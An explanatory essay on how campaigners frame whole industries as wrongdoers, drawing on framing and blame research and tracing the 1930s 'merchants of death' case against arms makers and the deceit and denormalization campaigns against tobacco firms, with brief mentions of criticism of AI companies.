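# Moral frames that cast industries as rogue, from merchants of death to reckless AI developers

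## What a moral frame is and how it turns an industry into a wrongdoer

A moral frame is a way of presenting an issue by identifying a wrong, a wrongdoer, a victim and a remedy. Campaigners have aimed such frames at whole industries for about a century. In the 1930s critics of the arms trade accused weapons makers of profiting from death. Later campaigns accused tobacco companies of deceiving their customers and fossil fuel companies of wrecking the climate. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face several accusations at once, including that they take creative work without permission and that they expose everyone to a danger nobody agreed to.

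The charge is the specific wrong an industry is accused of in each case, such as deceit, theft or recklessness. It threatens the industry's legitimacy, which is the general belief that its activity is proper and acceptable. Most industries, such as baking, have legitimacy without ever arguing for it. Two bodies of research help explain how an accusation can take it away. Scholars of communication and social movements study how people present issues, and moral psychologists study how people decide whom to blame.

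### Framing

The usual starting point is Entman's (1993) *Framing*, which describes framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them stand out, so as to define a problem, name a cause, pass a moral judgment or propose a remedy. A text need not do all four, and one sentence may do several. In Entman's Cold War example, American news reports on foreign affairs picked out certain events, such as civil wars, as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and endorsed US support for the other side.

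Framing also works by omission. Entman recounted an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the safe option was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When it was described as resulting in 400 deaths, 22 percent chose it. Survey research on AIDS comes closer to moral argument: a majority backed the rights of people with the disease when the question emphasized civil liberties, and mandatory testing when it emphasized public health.

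Neither result means that wording can persuade anyone of anything. Entman pointed out that a committed civil libertarian might reject mandatory testing however the pollster words the question, and readers can miss even a heavily emphasized idea if it clashes with what they already believe.

In *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, the sociologists Benford and Snow (2000) divided campaigners' framing work into three tasks. Diagnostic framing identifies the problem and who is to blame. Prognostic framing sets out a solution and a plan for reaching it. Motivational framing, which has no counterpart in Entman's list, gives people a reason to join in.

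People who agree on the problem often disagree on the culprit. Activists in the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s quarreled over whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the defense industry, capitalism, an outdated world order, or one or both superpowers. The choice of culprit tends to narrow the remedies that seem reasonable. Someone who blames moral decline, for example, sees little use in a law against arms exports. People can also blame one target and be angry at another. In a 1999 study that Benford and Snow cite, Dutch farmers blamed the European Union for their troubles but directed their anger at their own government or at politics in general. Attempts to motivate people can also discourage them. The more the disarmament activists stressed how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was, the less able they felt to do anything about it, and they compensated by appealing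 to duty.

### Resonance

A frame resonates to the extent that its audience finds it credible and important. According to Benford and Snow, credibility depends on whether campaigners' claims are consistent with one another and with the campaigners' own behavior, whether they can point to something in the world as evidence, and whether the audience respects the speaker. Peace groups therefore featured former insiders as speakers, including Admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg. A frame can seem credible without being true, because the evidence only has to look convincing to the people campaigners want to reach.

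A frame's importance to its audience depends on whether it touches values central to their lives, matches their everyday experience and fits the stories they grew up with. Benford and Snow call this half of resonance "salience". Pollsters use the word more narrowly, for how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about. Someone may find a charge against an industry convincing and still rank the issue low when voting.

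Benford and Snow describe all six factors as hypothetical, though they cite many case studies for the last. They also complain that accounts of contests between frames tend to be circular, since the winning frame is judged the most resonant because it won. Few researchers had studied frames that failed. The one systematic study they found, by Snow and Daniel Cress, compared 15 organizations of homeless people in eight US cities. It identified six combinations of conditions that led to results, and a strong diagnosis or a clear plan appeared in these more consistently than any organizational, tactical or political factor. Polletta and Chen (2011), drawing partly on the same study, report that clear, focused and coherent frames are more likely to persuade people.

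### Agents and victims

*Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) suggests why a frame with a villain has special force. It argues that people carry a simple template of wrongdoing, in which one mind intends harm and another suffers it. When researchers asked about 100 people to name a morally wrong act, 51 percent named killing, rape or some other direct and intentional harm, while 19 percent named stealing. When either the intending mind or the suffering one is missing, people tend to supply it. A court in medieval France, for example, tried and hanged a pig found next to a dead child.

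Other psychologists, including Jonathan Haidt, hold that loyalty, authority and purity are moral concerns in their own right, so Gray and colleagues have to argue that people who condemn flag burning also perceive a victim. The dispute matters less for industries, because nearly every accusation against an industry alleges harm to somebody.

A company fits the role of the intending mind unusually well. In surveys, people judge minds on two separate scales, the capacity to plan and act and the capacity to feel, and they rate companies high on the first and low on the second. As a result, companies drew anger as villains but no sympathy as victims in the four experiments of Rai and Diermeier's *Corporations are Cyborgs* (2015). A technology has no intentions for anyone to resent. A habit such as smoking harms the person who chooses it, but the template needs a separate wrongdoer and victim,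 just as, Gray and colleagues observe, taking money out of your own wallet is not theft. Naming a company gives the accuser a wrongdoer that people see as having intentions and that is separate from the victim. This last step is a natural inference from the model, but no experiment described here compared a company directly with a technology or a habit.

People can judge the same company differently depending on whether it is described as an organization or as the people who run it. Tang, Koval and colleagues ran seven experiments on this in *The Morality of Organization vs. Organized Members*. In one, some of the 213 participants read that Keller's Market was a catering company of three people, while others read that three named caterers owned and ran it. After a bad outcome, those who read the company version thought the business had more control over events and held it more responsible.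 An accused firm thus has a reason to show its employees in its advertisements. In earlier research, Tang and colleagues also found that people usually judge organizations more harshly than individuals for the same misdeed. One study found the opposite when a firm broke a contract for a better offer, which people saw as ordinary business.

Once people cast someone as a wrongdoer or a victim, they tend to keep that view. Across seven studies, Gray and Wegner (2009), in *Moral typecasting*, found that people see wrongdoers as less vulnerable to harm and victims as less capable of doing wrong. If this also applies to industries, an industry that already looks like a villain will gain little by complaining of persecution, and campaigners will do best with victims whom nobody could blame.

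Few companies set out to hurt anyone, but an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe suggests that they can still fit the template. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave people in a Manhattan park a story about a chairman who approves a profitable program after hearing that it will harm the environment, and who says he does not care about that at all. Of these readers, 82 percent said he harmed the environment intentionally. Others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and 77 percent of them said he did not help the environment intentionally. Only 78 people took part, but a second experiment, about a lieutenant and his soldiers, gave a similar result. Ordinary audiences, then, can treat foresight and indifference as intent, which is why accusers prize memos showing that executives knew about the harm.

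People blame a firm less when the chain of events linking it to the victim is long or hard to see. In one study, people judged a drug company less harshly when it raised a price through an intermediary than when it did so itself. After the BP oil spill of 2010, angry Americans targeted BP filling stations, but the company had sold them years before, so independent owners were hurt instead. According to Shoemaker (2019), people struggled to find another proper target, and the anger soon faded.

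### Conduct, product, industry

Accusers criticize different things, and they often shift from one to another during a campaign without saying so. Critics of conduct object to what a particular firm did. They assume a decent firm could run the same business properly, so their criticism leads to fines, new rules or new managers.

Stigma attaches to a product, which people come to see as dirty or shameful. They avoid it or look down on its users, but may overlook its maker. Public health campaigners faced this problem with cigarettes and responded with industry denormalization, the strategy of presenting tobacco companies, not smokers, as abnormal and blameworthy.

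Denying an industry's legitimacy means holding that no firm could run the business decently, so reform makes no sense as a remedy. American abolitionists came to reject slavery in this way. Many people had believed that southern slaveholders were good Christians who generally treated the people they enslaved well, and that gradual reform could deal with the sin. Ketelaars (2016) relates in *What strikes the responsive chord* that abolitionist depictions of slavery's horrors shattered both beliefs. Abolition and reform can also coexist in one movement. Benford and Snow describe a US campaign against the death penalty in which abolitionists want to end executions, litigators try to save one client at a time, and each camp knows it needs the other.

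### One river, three accusations

Suppose a factory keeps solvent in a tank beside a river. The solvent gets into the water, fish die for miles downstream, and a town has to stop drinking from the river for a week. An accuser can describe this in at least three ways.

In the first telling, a flood worse than any on record split the tank. The problem is a misfortune and the cause is the weather, so there is little to condemn. Clean-up, compensation and perhaps a higher flood wall would be enough. The firm may still be prosecuted. The Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for judges in England and Wales, notes that such offences carry strict liability there, so a prosecutor need not prove fault. Its guideline includes a level of "low or no culpability" for accidents and for the acts of a rogue employee.

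If the tank had been rusting for years and nobody had inspected it, the story would be about a failure of care instead of the weather. The obvious remedies would then be inspections, a maintenance rule and a fine. Under US law, a negligent discharge can bring a year in prison and a fine of $2,500 to $25,000 a day, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's page *Criminal Provisions of Water Pollution*.

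Or suppose managers opened the valve themselves because proper disposal cost more, and they knew the town drank the water. This is the poisoning story, and its remedy is punishment rather than rules. Named people are prosecuted, and the plant may be closed. For a knowing discharge, the EPA lists penalties of up to three years in prison and fines of up to $50,000 a day. If the offenders also knew they were putting someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the maximum prison term rises to 15 years, and a company can be fined up to $1 million.

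Strictly speaking, the managers intended to save money, not to poison anybody. People ignore this distinction in everyday speech, as the chairman experiment showed, and so do some policy scholars. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories*, which sets out the political scientist Deborah Stone's types of causal story, treats as intentional the harm done by cigarette makers who kept selling after they had evidence of it. Judges use a finer scale, on which the Sentencing Council places recklessness between negligence and deliberate action. Someone is reckless if they foresee a risk of offending, or are wilfully blind to it, and take it anyway. An accuser who cannot show that the managers opened the valve may still be able to show that they were reckless, because they had read the warnings about the rust.

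None of the three stories challenges the legitimacy of the solvent trade itself. To do that, the accuser would have to claim that every solvent plant pollutes its river, because nobody can make solvent cleanly or nobody can do so at a profit. The remedy would then be to phase out production. This claim is harder to prove, and a single clean plant would seriously weaken the accuser's case.

### Five questions for any charge

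- Who is the victim? A town with foul water is easier to picture than a slightly higher rate of illness across a country, and people judge a wrong more severely when the sufferer is plain to see.
- Did the victim choose the risk? A worker who took the factory job for higher pay, knowing about the solvent, stands differently from a family downstream. The family faces an imposed risk, a danger to which others expose people without their agreement.
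- Did the firm know? The answer separates accident from recklessness and worse, and it often turns on internal documents.
- What remedy follows? A charge of negligence supports inspections. It does not support abolishing the industry, and a campaign that asks for abolition on that basis has a gap between its diagnosis and its demand.
- What reply is open to the firm? It may dispute the facts, blame a rogue employee, argue that the victims accepted the danger, or offer a counter-narrative, a story that defends its legitimacy by pointing to the good it does. In Knobe's two experiments, people gave the decision-makers 4.8 points of blame out of 6 for harm they did not care about, and 1.4 points of praise for a benefit they did not care about. A firm that wants credit for its benefits may have to show that it meant to bring them about.

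## Profiting from death: arms makers in the 1930s

In the mid-1930s many Americans believed that weapons makers and bankers had drawn the United States into the First World War to make money. Critics called them "merchants of death". A Senate committee under Gerald Nye, a Republican from North Dakota, investigated the charge for 18 months, questioning executives and going through company records. It confirmed much of what critics said about how the firms did business, but it could not show that they had caused America's entry into the war.

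### How the label took hold

People were already accusing arms makers of stirring up wars before 1914, sometimes with good reason. Around 1909 H. H. Mulliner, the director of a British ordnance firm, spread a false story that Germany was about to overtake Britain in shipbuilding, and Parliament responded by paying for four new ships. The phrase "merchants of death" came later, and in 1932 the French journalist Xavier de Hauteclocque used a version of it for Basil Zaharoff of the British arms firm Vickers. The libertarian historian Tooley writes in *Merchants of Death Revisited* that Vickers under Zaharoff had armed both sides in the Boer War.

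The phrase reached a mass American audience in 1934. Fortune's *Arms and the Men* (1934) put the cost of killing a soldier in the world war at $25,000, much of it profit for the arms maker, and compared this with the $100 or less that a gangster's killing usually cost. *Reader's Digest* reprinted the article. Engelbrecht and Hanighen's book *The Merchants of Death* (1934) told the history of the big arms firms. The American Conservative's *Merchants of Death* describes the book as an instant bestseller and a Book of the Month Club selection.

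In the chapter of their book that appears in CFR Education's *Primary Sources from the Interwar Neutrality Debate*, Engelbrecht and Hanighen wrote that the war had produced 21,000 new American millionaires and raised Du Pont's share price from $20 to $1,000. They also wrote that American munitions exports rose from $40 million in 1914 to $1.29 billion in 1916, and that munitions shares fell by between 5 and 40 percent whenever there was talk of peace.

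*Merchants of Death* was also milder than its title. "The arms industry did not create the war system," Engelbrecht and Hanighen wrote. They thought the war system had created the arms industry, and they traced the trouble to nationalism and militarism among ordinary people. Few remembered this argument, but the title, which identified a villain, lasted. By the 1960s, Tooley complains, professors who had not read the book were telling students that it blamed the war solely on munitions makers, a view Engelbrecht and Hanighen had explicitly rejected.

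### The Senate investigates

The inquiry began in 1933, when the peace campaigner Dorothy Detzer, of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, approached Nye and two other senators, according to Spartacus Educational's *Munitions Investigating Committee*. One of them, George Norris, thought Nye would be a good choice to lead the inquiry, partly because Nye's state, North Dakota, had no major industry with close ties to munitions. In April 1934 the Senate authorized a committee to investigate charges that arms makers were "actively fomenting war" and to consider a government monopoly of arms manufacture, as United Press Association's *U.S. Investigation of Arms Trust* reported at the time. President Franklin Roosevelt backed the committee.

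Nye announced his conclusions before his committee had finished gathering evidence. He promised that the investigation would show war to be "a matter of profit for the few", according to *Merchants of Death*, an account by the U.S. Senate's historians. In October 1934, a month after the hearings opened, he told radio listeners that the witnesses were "nothing more than international racketeers", as quoted by Common Dreams. The committee went on to hold 93 hearings and question more than 200 people, including the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. and Pierre du Pont.

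### From profit to war

The full charge ran in three steps:

1. Arms makers and bankers made large profits from war.
2. They therefore promoted war.
3. Their efforts drew the United States into the First World War in 1917.

Nobody seriously disputes the profits. Tooley, working from the 1934 book, reports that Du Pont made about $6 million a year before the war and an average of $58 million a year during it, while U.S. Steel's annual profits rose from $105 million to about $240 million. But profit alone does not make a company a wrongdoer. Nobody called American farmers merchants of death for selling wheat, corn and mules to the Allies.

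The evidence that firms promoted arms buying is strong, and much of it comes from their own letters. The Nye Committee (1936) concluded that nearly every American munitions company it investigated had at times used what amounted to bribery to win business from foreign officials. The firms also played customers off against each other. Boeing's agent in China sold ten planes to a breakaway government in Canton and reported that the sale was "quite a stimulant" to business with the recognized government in Nanking. One salesman of police and military supplies remarked that in his business "a fellow has to wish for trouble to make a living". While a $617 million naval bill was before Congress, the president of a Maine shipyard asked a newspaper publisher to reprint a discredited scare story about Japan. Shipbuilders also paid an agent at the Geneva naval conference of 1927, which would have cut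 deeply into $53.7 million of cruiser orders if it had succeeded. The agent claimed credit for its failure.

Such letters made the arms industry look like the indifferent chairman in Knobe's experiment, because they showed people who knew that their sales might feed a conflict and did not mind. The committee accepted, however, that bribery was common among foreign competitors too, and that the heads of some American companies apparently did not know about the bribery and disliked the practice. Most of the evidence concerned places far from the battlefields of 1917. The historian Shorten writes in *International Bankers, Postwar Settlement, and the Progressive Party of 1924* that the committee concentrated on the firms' part in South American wars and in rearming Germany.

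The Nye Committee conceded that its evidence did not show that wars had started "solely because of the activities of munitions makers", the claim that mattered most to the public. It made the weaker argument that wars rarely have a single cause, but that leaving selfish interests free to "goad and frighten nations into military activity" endangers peace. That is a good argument for regulating arms sales, but it does not show that Du Pont or anyone else took the country to war. The U.S. Senate historians say the committee found little hard evidence of an active conspiracy among arms makers.

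Nye's account of the bankers' role changed. His bluntest claim, quoted by the online textbook HippoCampus, was that the United States had fought "to save the skins of American bankers" with $2 billion in loans to the Allies at risk. In February 1936 he said it would be unfair to claim that the Morgan bank took the country to war to save its investment, but that bankers were at the center of a system that made war inevitable. By July 1939, according to Spartacus Educational, he was telling Congress that, to his knowledge, no committee member had ever blamed munitions makers for taking the country to war. He now said the main cause was a war boom that many others had shared in.

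This last version is the most plausible of the three. It doesn't require a conspiracy. By late 1915 the Allies were spending so much in America that their defeat would have hurt businesses of every kind, and trade with them put American ships and passengers in the way of German submarines. A simpler explanation, though, is that President Woodrow Wilson asked for war because Germany was sinking American ships. This version also leaves the frame without a clear wrongdoer, because readers were unlikely to hate an industry that included them. Senator Bennett Champ Clark, a committee member, wrote in June 1936 that the profit-making interests behind American policy had "spread to nearly everybody in the country".

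The inquiry ended because Nye criticized Wilson. Early in 1936 he suggested that Wilson, a Democrat who had died in 1924, had withheld essential information from Congress as it considered declaring war. Carter Glass, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, denounced Nye while pounding a desk until his knuckles bled. The Senate, which had a Democratic majority, cut off the inquiry's funding.

### Banning the profit

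Removing private profit from the arms trade was a popular proposal for preventing war. *Students Oppose Private Manufacture of Munitions*, in The Harvard Crimson, reports on a March 1936 poll at Harvard that asked, "Should the manufacture and sale of war munitions for private profit be prohibited?" Of the 945 people who voted, 678, or 72 percent, said yes. The newspaper thought this matched national sentiment and credited the Senate hearings, but a single poll of students cannot show either. In Britain, volunteers for the Peace Ballot of 1934 and 1935 went door to door with almost the same question, with the added words "by international agreement". More than ten million people answered yes, although a canvass by peace campaigners probably attracted people who agreed with them.

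Many Americans also wanted more weapons. Gallup's *Public Opinion On U.S. Neutrality & Defense* shows that in December 1935, 48 percent wanted to spend more on the army, 54 percent on the navy and 74 percent on the air force. No more than 11 percent wanted to spend less on any of them. A person can object to Du Pont making money from shells and still want the country to have plenty of shells made by someone else.

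The army already made its own rifles and field artillery, and the navy built half the battleships. But in December 1934 the War Department told the Nye Committee that private industry was essential. Press Association's *Munitions Manufacture* reported the department's memorandum, which said that in a war as large as the last one, output of artillery ammunition would have to rise by 180,000 percent over peacetime needs. The committee's *Munitions Industry* (1936), a report on plans for wartime mobilization, observed that practically every important industry would supply the armed forces in a major war, so there was no separate arms industry to nationalize. Limits on profit would not work well either, because the government would depend on companies for information about their costs and would be in no position to seize their plants. A War Department witness admitted that he did not know how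 to take the profit out of war and still get the supplies.

Congress restricted the arms trade but never nationalized the industry. The Neutrality Act of August 1935 banned arms sales to countries at war and set up a board to license arms exports. Teaching American History's *A Senator Defends the First Neutrality Act* recounts that Senator Clark, a member of the committee, argued for extending the act in *Harper's* that December, and that Congress added a ban on loans to countries at war in 1936. These measures followed closely from the charge that weapons sales and bank loans had pulled the country into the last war, since stopping both should then keep it out of the next. An attempt to hold exports of oil, copper and steel to normal levels failed, although trade in these goods could sustain a war boom just as well as arms sales could.

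U.S. Senate historians credit the committee with inspiring three neutrality acts. Events also built support for the acts. Japan had invaded Manchuria, Italy was about to attack Ethiopia, and many Americans wanted to stay out of foreign wars regardless of what they thought of Du Pont. The hearings probably influenced the law most by making arms and loans the targets of its bans.

### When the country needed weapons

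The frame lost influence within about five years. The Neutrality Act treated an attacker and its victim alike, which looked prudent in 1935 but much less so after Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. Congress lifted the arms embargo that November. In March 1941 the Senate voted 60 to 31, over Nye's opposition, to pass Lend-Lease, which supplied weapons to Britain.

The old evidence about Du Pont's fortune and its agents' bribes still held, but acting on the charge now seemed riskier. A government that shut out private arms makers in 1940 would have left the country, and Britain, more exposed to an obvious danger. Hitler was also a far more convincing villain than a gunpowder company. An industry accused of endangering the public has a strong defense if it can show that the public would be in greater danger without it. AI companies now use a form of this defense when they argue that slowing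 down would help China.

Fewer Americans also regarded entry into the last war as a mistake. Gallup (1941) reported this shift in *Stay Out of Europe's 'Shooting War' but Help Great Britain, Voters Say*, under the heading "Fewer think we erred in 1917". In April 1941, 39 percent said entering the war had been a mistake and 43 percent said it had not. Most of the public still wanted to stay out of the fighting in Europe. So the charge weakened while Americans mainly wanted to arm themselves and help Britain, before they were willing to fight.

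Nye, the chief spokesman for the "merchants of death" argument, did not help it. In September 1941 the aviator Charles Lindbergh listed "the Jewish" among the groups pushing the country toward war. Nye supported him, and some people called Nye an anti-Semite as a result. Attacks on international bankers had always been open to anti-Semitic use. Shorten finds that Nye's politics also changed in these years, from a critique of business influence over foreign policy to a conservative suspicion of big government.

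Public suspicion of profiteers persisted, and when Gallup (1941) asked in October 1941 who was most active in trying to get the country into the war, big business and profiteers came second. This suspicion no longer stopped Congress from buying weapons, but it helped make wartime profiteering a respectable subject for investigation. From March 1941 Senator Harry Truman led a committee that looked for waste and overcharging in war production, and estimates of its savings run to $10 billion or more. Truman, who called Nye's inquiry "pure demagoguery", investigated misconduct by firms whose work he supported. Export licensing also survived, and the State Department still licenses American arms sales abroad.

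The idea of an improper partnership between arms firms and the state also outlasted the 1930s. In 1936 the Nye Committee warned of an "unhealthy alliance" between suppliers and the military that served private interests in the name of patriotism. In 1961 President Dwight Eisenhower gave a similar worry its lasting name, the military-industrial complex. The phrase "merchants of death" came back into use during the Vietnam War.

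### New targets

Critics still invoke Nye. Jacobin's *Congress Must Investigate War Profiteers Once Again* (2026) calls for a new inquiry and names Boeing, General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and RTX. Companies that sell AI to the armed forces face similar criticism. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) counted more than $5.8 billion that the Pentagon had earmarked in the last fiscal year for work by nine AI firms, and described a "military-technology complex". *Welcome to the Era of the AI-Powered War Machine* (Abou-Elias and Hartung, 2026), published in *The Nation*, attacked Palantir, a data and AI contractor, and the "techno-optimists" around it. The label "merchants of death" does not seem to have caught on for these firms. Their large civilian businesses are unlikely to be the reason, because Du Pont had one too.

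The phrase had more success when applied to cigarette makers, as in Larry White's *Merchants of Death* (1988), a book about the American tobacco industry. The charge against arms makers had been weakest on causation, because many events separated an arms sale from a declaration of war. Cigarettes kill the people who smoke them, and by 1988 the medical evidence for this was overwhelming. But smokers had chosen to buy cigarettes, whereas conscripts had no choice about going to the front, so tobacco's accusers had to explain why the industry was still to blame.

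## Deceiving customers: the case against tobacco firms

The charge of deceit cast smokers as victims and the companies as wrongdoers. People who smoke knowing the danger have accepted it, but choosing to smoke counts for much less if the seller hid the danger or how hard it would be to stop. The charge also undercut the manufacturers' favorite defense, that adults are free to choose, because people need honest information to choose freely.

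### What the companies knew

To prove deceit, an accuser has to show, usually from the company's own papers, that it told the public something it knew was false. In 1946 Brown and Williamson advertised Raleigh cigarettes with the baseball star Babe Ruth and told readers that no other leading brand was safer to smoke. The firm may have believed this, so the false claim alone does not prove deceit.

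Tobacco executives said very different things about addiction in private and in public. According to UNDO's *Why do we let the tobacco industry keep lying to us?*, a page from California's current anti-tobacco campaign, an executive remarked in 1953 how fortunate it was "that cigarettes are a habit they can't break". In April 1994, seven tobacco executives swore before a congressional committee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. On disease, the firms only had to keep the question open, without convincing anyone that smoking was safe. "Doubt is our product" was how a 1969 industry memo summed up this method.

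In August 2006, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia settled much of the factual argument with its ruling in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*. The government had brought this civil case under a racketeering law that Congress wrote for organized crime. Judge Gladys Kessler found that the major companies had covered up the risks of smoking for decades. In a passage quoted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*, she wrote that they had sold a deadly product "with zeal, with deception" and without caring how their profits harmed other people.

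Most of Kessler's remedies addressed the companies' lying. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2006), she ordered the companies to keep their litigation documents public for 15 years and to give the government marketing data for 10 years, and she disbanded several trade and research associations. She also ordered corrective statements in newspapers and on television. The companies' appeals delayed these statements until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

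Cigarettes stayed on sale throughout. Even an honest manufacturer would be selling a product that kills about half of its long-term users, so anyone who wanted to drive the industry out of respectable society had to turn a charge about the firms' conduct into one against the whole trade.

### Blaming the seller

Health campaigns had traditionally asked smokers to change. Industry denormalization uses many of the same facts against the companies. *Tobacco Industry Denormalization* (2004) is a manifesto for the strategy by the Non-Smokers' Rights Association, a Canadian campaign group. It advises health workers to say that "tobacco industry products", rather than smoking, kill 47,000 Canadians a year, which puts the blame on the industry.

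The association also often compared the industry to the mosquito that spreads malaria, an image it took from Gro Harlem Brundtland, then head of the World Health Organization. The comparison explains how an epidemic spreads, but it doesn't explain why the industry was morally to blame. The association blamed the industry for its record of lying. It argued that this record covered the whole industry, since Canadian and American firms had misled customers in the same ways and their executives had even attended the same meetings. If that is right, no cigarette company can be held up as a decent exception.

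California had put the idea on television in 1990. Two years earlier, its voters had raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and reserved a fifth of the revenue for anti-tobacco education. That share came to more than $100 million a year at first. Paul Keye, whose agency made the first advertisements, later recalled that the companies had not featured in the original plan, but his team got angry because it kept running into the industry's arguments on every topic it studied. The first television advertisement, "Industry Spokesman", made tobacco executives look both ridiculous and wicked by showing them discussing the need to hook children and laughing that they are "not in this for our health".

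The industry reacted within about a week. The president of the Tobacco Institute, its lobbying organization, sent colleagues a plan to get legislators and friendly groups to oppose the advertisements. R.J. Reynolds tried to move the argument back to smokers. According to SourceWatch's *RJR's efforts to undermine California anti-tobacco ad campaign*, it planned to "positively reinforce smoker self-esteem" and run emotional advertisements about civil rights and intolerance. If smokers took an attack on the company as an attack on themselves, millions of people would have a reason to defend it.

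### A new target for teenage rebellion

In April 1998, Florida took the charge to teenagers, using the tobacco companies' money. Hicks writes in *The strategy behind Florida's “truth” campaign* that the state's $11.3 billion legal settlement included $200 million for a two-year program of youth education and marketing. Hicks was president of Crispin Porter & Bogusky, the advertising agency the state hired.

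The agency sent interviewers to skate parks and shopping malls. According to the NSMC's *truth®*, a case study of the campaign, every teenager they met already knew that smoking kills, and the danger was part of the attraction. Cigarettes were a cheap and visible way to show that you made your own decisions, so another warning from adults was likely to make them more appealing. Many also thought that farmers made cigarettes, so they knew about the harm but did not see anyone as having done wrong.

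The agency's working title for the campaign was "Rage". In March 1998, 600 students met to discuss it and voted for "truth" instead. The resulting strategy had a few firm rules, including never to preach or condemn smokers. In February 2000 the American Legacy Foundation, a charity created as a result of the 1998 settlement between the big tobacco companies and 46 states, expanded the campaign nationwide.

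*The Truth* (Xavier, 2007) describes "Body Bags", one of its first advertisements. A truck stops outside the New York headquarters of Philip Morris, which a caption identifies as "a major tobacco company". Teenagers unload white body bags and lay them in the road. A young man with a megaphone asks the people inside whether they know how many people tobacco kills every day. An executive with a blurred face appears at a window. The young man says they will leave the bags there so that the company can see what 1,200 people look like, and the campaign's logo appears over a street full of bags. The film is in black and white, with a shaky camera and no music.

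Nobody in the advertisement tells the viewer not to smoke. The teenagers publicly defy somebody powerful, as a cigarette was supposed to let them do, and they look braver than the man behind the glass. Because buying the company's product now means doing what he wants, viewers who want to rebel have to side with the people in the street. The advertisement also fits the template of wrongdoing that Gray and colleagues describe, since it shows the person who plans the harm at the window and the victims on the road below.

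"Body Bags" accuses the company of killing. Another early spot directly accused it of lying, by showing an attempt to deliver a lie detector to the same building. SHOOT, an advertising trade magazine, reported that the first round of advertisements drew considerable protest from the networks ABC, NBC and CBS.

### Did fewer teenagers smoke?

Hicks reports early results from Florida, where the share of students who had used tobacco in the past month fell between 1998 and 2000 from 18.5 to 11.1 percent in middle schools and from 27.4 to 22.6 percent in high schools. These figures cannot show how much of the decline the campaign caused, because other events in those two years could also have reduced tobacco use.

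Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence of a dose-response relationship between 'truth' antismoking ads and youth smoking*, estimated how much the national "truth" campaign had reduced youth smoking. They used yearly surveys of a national sample of about 50,000 students in grades 8, 10 and 12, from 1997 to 2002, and related trends in smoking to how heavily the advertisements had run. Smoking fell from 25.3 percent in 1999 to 18.0 percent in 2002, and they attributed about 22 percent of that 7.3-point fall, or roughly 1.6 points, to the campaign. That is a large effect for advertising, but by their estimate nearly four-fifths of the decline had other causes.

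A follow-up had a stronger design because it tracked the same people over time. Farrelly, Nonnemaker and colleagues (2009), in *The influence of the national truth® campaign on smoking initiation*, analyzed yearly interviews with 8,904 adolescents in 210 media markets between 1997 and 2004. Exposure to the campaign was associated with a 20 percent lower risk of starting to smoke. They calculated that the campaign had prevented about 450,000 adolescents from trying cigarettes by 2004. That number, which campaigners often repeat, comes from a statistical model, and some of those adolescents may have tried a cigarette later.

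Philip Morris was running its own youth campaign at the time. The company planned to spend about $100 million on youth smoking prevention in the first year, mostly on advertising, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Study Finds Philip Morris’…*. The campaign's slogan was "Think. Don't Smoke", and its advertisements showed role-model teenagers explaining why they had decided not to smoke.

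*The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) compared the two campaigns using a school survey in seven communities. Among students who did not smoke at the start, those who often remembered seeing "truth" had 25 percent lower odds of becoming smokers than those who rarely did. Frequent recall of Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" was not linked to taking up smoking, but among students who had earlier said they would not smoke soon, it was linked to 76 percent higher odds of later intending to. *Getting to the truth* (Farrelly, Healton and colleagues, 2002), which used an earlier telephone survey, had also linked the Philip Morris campaign to intentions to smoke.

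Critics suspected Philip Morris of making weak advertisements on purpose. Whether or not it did, comparing a campaign with a cigarette maker's is a poor test of the charge of deceit, because the two campaigns differed in sponsor, tone, style and intended audience as well as in message. The Philip Morris advertisements were not useless, since among low-risk students frequent recall of them was associated with stronger disapproval of smoking.

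Memory is also a doubtful measure of exposure, since teenagers who dislike smoking may pay more attention to advertisements against it. Davis and colleagues replied that smokers and nonsmokers remembered the campaigns about equally. But they had turned to memory only after an experiment failed. The experiment increased "truth" advertising in two of the seven communities, after a random draw among matched communities. The extra advertising only modestly changed how many students knew the campaign, and it had no significant effect on their smoking. With so few communities, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. More than half of the students dropped out before the last survey, though Davis and colleagues adjusted for this.

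Later work is less encouraging. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* (Colston, Xie and colleagues, 2021) followed national samples of high school seniors for one or two years. Among the 7,502 who had never smoked, those who lived where "truth" and state advertisements ran most heavily were no less likely to start. Colston and colleagues suggest the campaigns may have had a short-term effect that wore off. The students were also at the upper end of the age range "truth" was aimed at, and many had left home by the second interview.

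### Sixty studies and nine outcomes

The broadest assessment is a 2012 review of 60 articles on industry denormalization published up to 2010. It covered nine smoking-related outcomes, including how many people smoked, started smoking or intended to quit, as well as attitudes toward the companies. Most of the research was American, and most concerned teenagers.

In most of the studies, young people who had seen more anti-industry advertising or thought worse of the companies smoked less and were less likely to start. Smokers who believed that the companies had deceived them were more likely to say they intended to quit. But in a study of smokers in four countries, those who held the strongest views against the industry at the start were no more likely than others to have quit by the second interview.

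Results were mixed on whether the strategy lowered people's intentions to smoke, made teenagers feel able to take on the industry, or increased support for regulation. The findings on intentions differed by study design. Many surveys found a benefit, but three randomized trials found that advertisements about industry manipulation did not reduce teenagers' intentions to smoke. In one of those trials, with Virginia high school students, advertisements about how badly smokers' lives had turned out worked better.

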